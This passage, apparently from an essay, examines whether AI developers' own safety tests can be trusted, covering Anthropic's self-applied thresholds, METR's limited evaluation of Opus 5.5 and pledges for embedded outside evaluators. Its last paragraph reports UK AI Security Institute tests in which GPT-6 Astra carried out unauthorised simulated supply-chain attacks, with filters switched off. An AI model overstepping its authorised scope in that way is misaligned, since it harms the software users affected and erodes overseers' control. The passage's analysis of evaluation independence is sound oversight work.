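Developers have good reasons to test their own models. They know how they trained the models, and only OpenAI could have built a simulation from 54,000 of its own staff's tasks. But developers also profit from a release, choose which tests to run and set the standard for passing. Anthropic's August report, for example, lists updated thresholds for two kinds of dangerous capability, which the company itself applies. The updates may be improvements, but readers have to take that partly on trust. The report also includes a review of its risk assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model, so the review is not independent.

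OpenAI gave up a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which is evidence that developers do not always find their own products safe. The decision does not show that OpenAI's safety standard was high enough, because nobody outside the company has seen what the standard was.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators from other organisations to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same (ANI, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*). Ten days after the call, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, its first model since then. The company names Frontier Design and METR among the outside organisations that tested it.

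METR's external evaluation was narrow in scope. METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement and had ten business days of remote access to run five capability tasks. It mainly asked whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds and that its summary does not assess the model's alignment. Its findings are therefore not evidence for the audit scores or the "low" rating.

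An embedded evaluator could check those too if the company let it read the audit transcripts, add its own scenarios and publish its findings without the company's approval. Without these terms, the pledges will have little value. Even with these terms, an evaluator that depends on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it.

A separate test can add to a developer's own results, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found it more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks on a software supply chain in a simulation. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that it completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's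 cybersecurity filters switched off. Both results can be right, because the tasks were different and a more capable model will finish more of the attacks it starts. To judge how willing each model was to overstep, a buyer would also need to know how many attacks it started.
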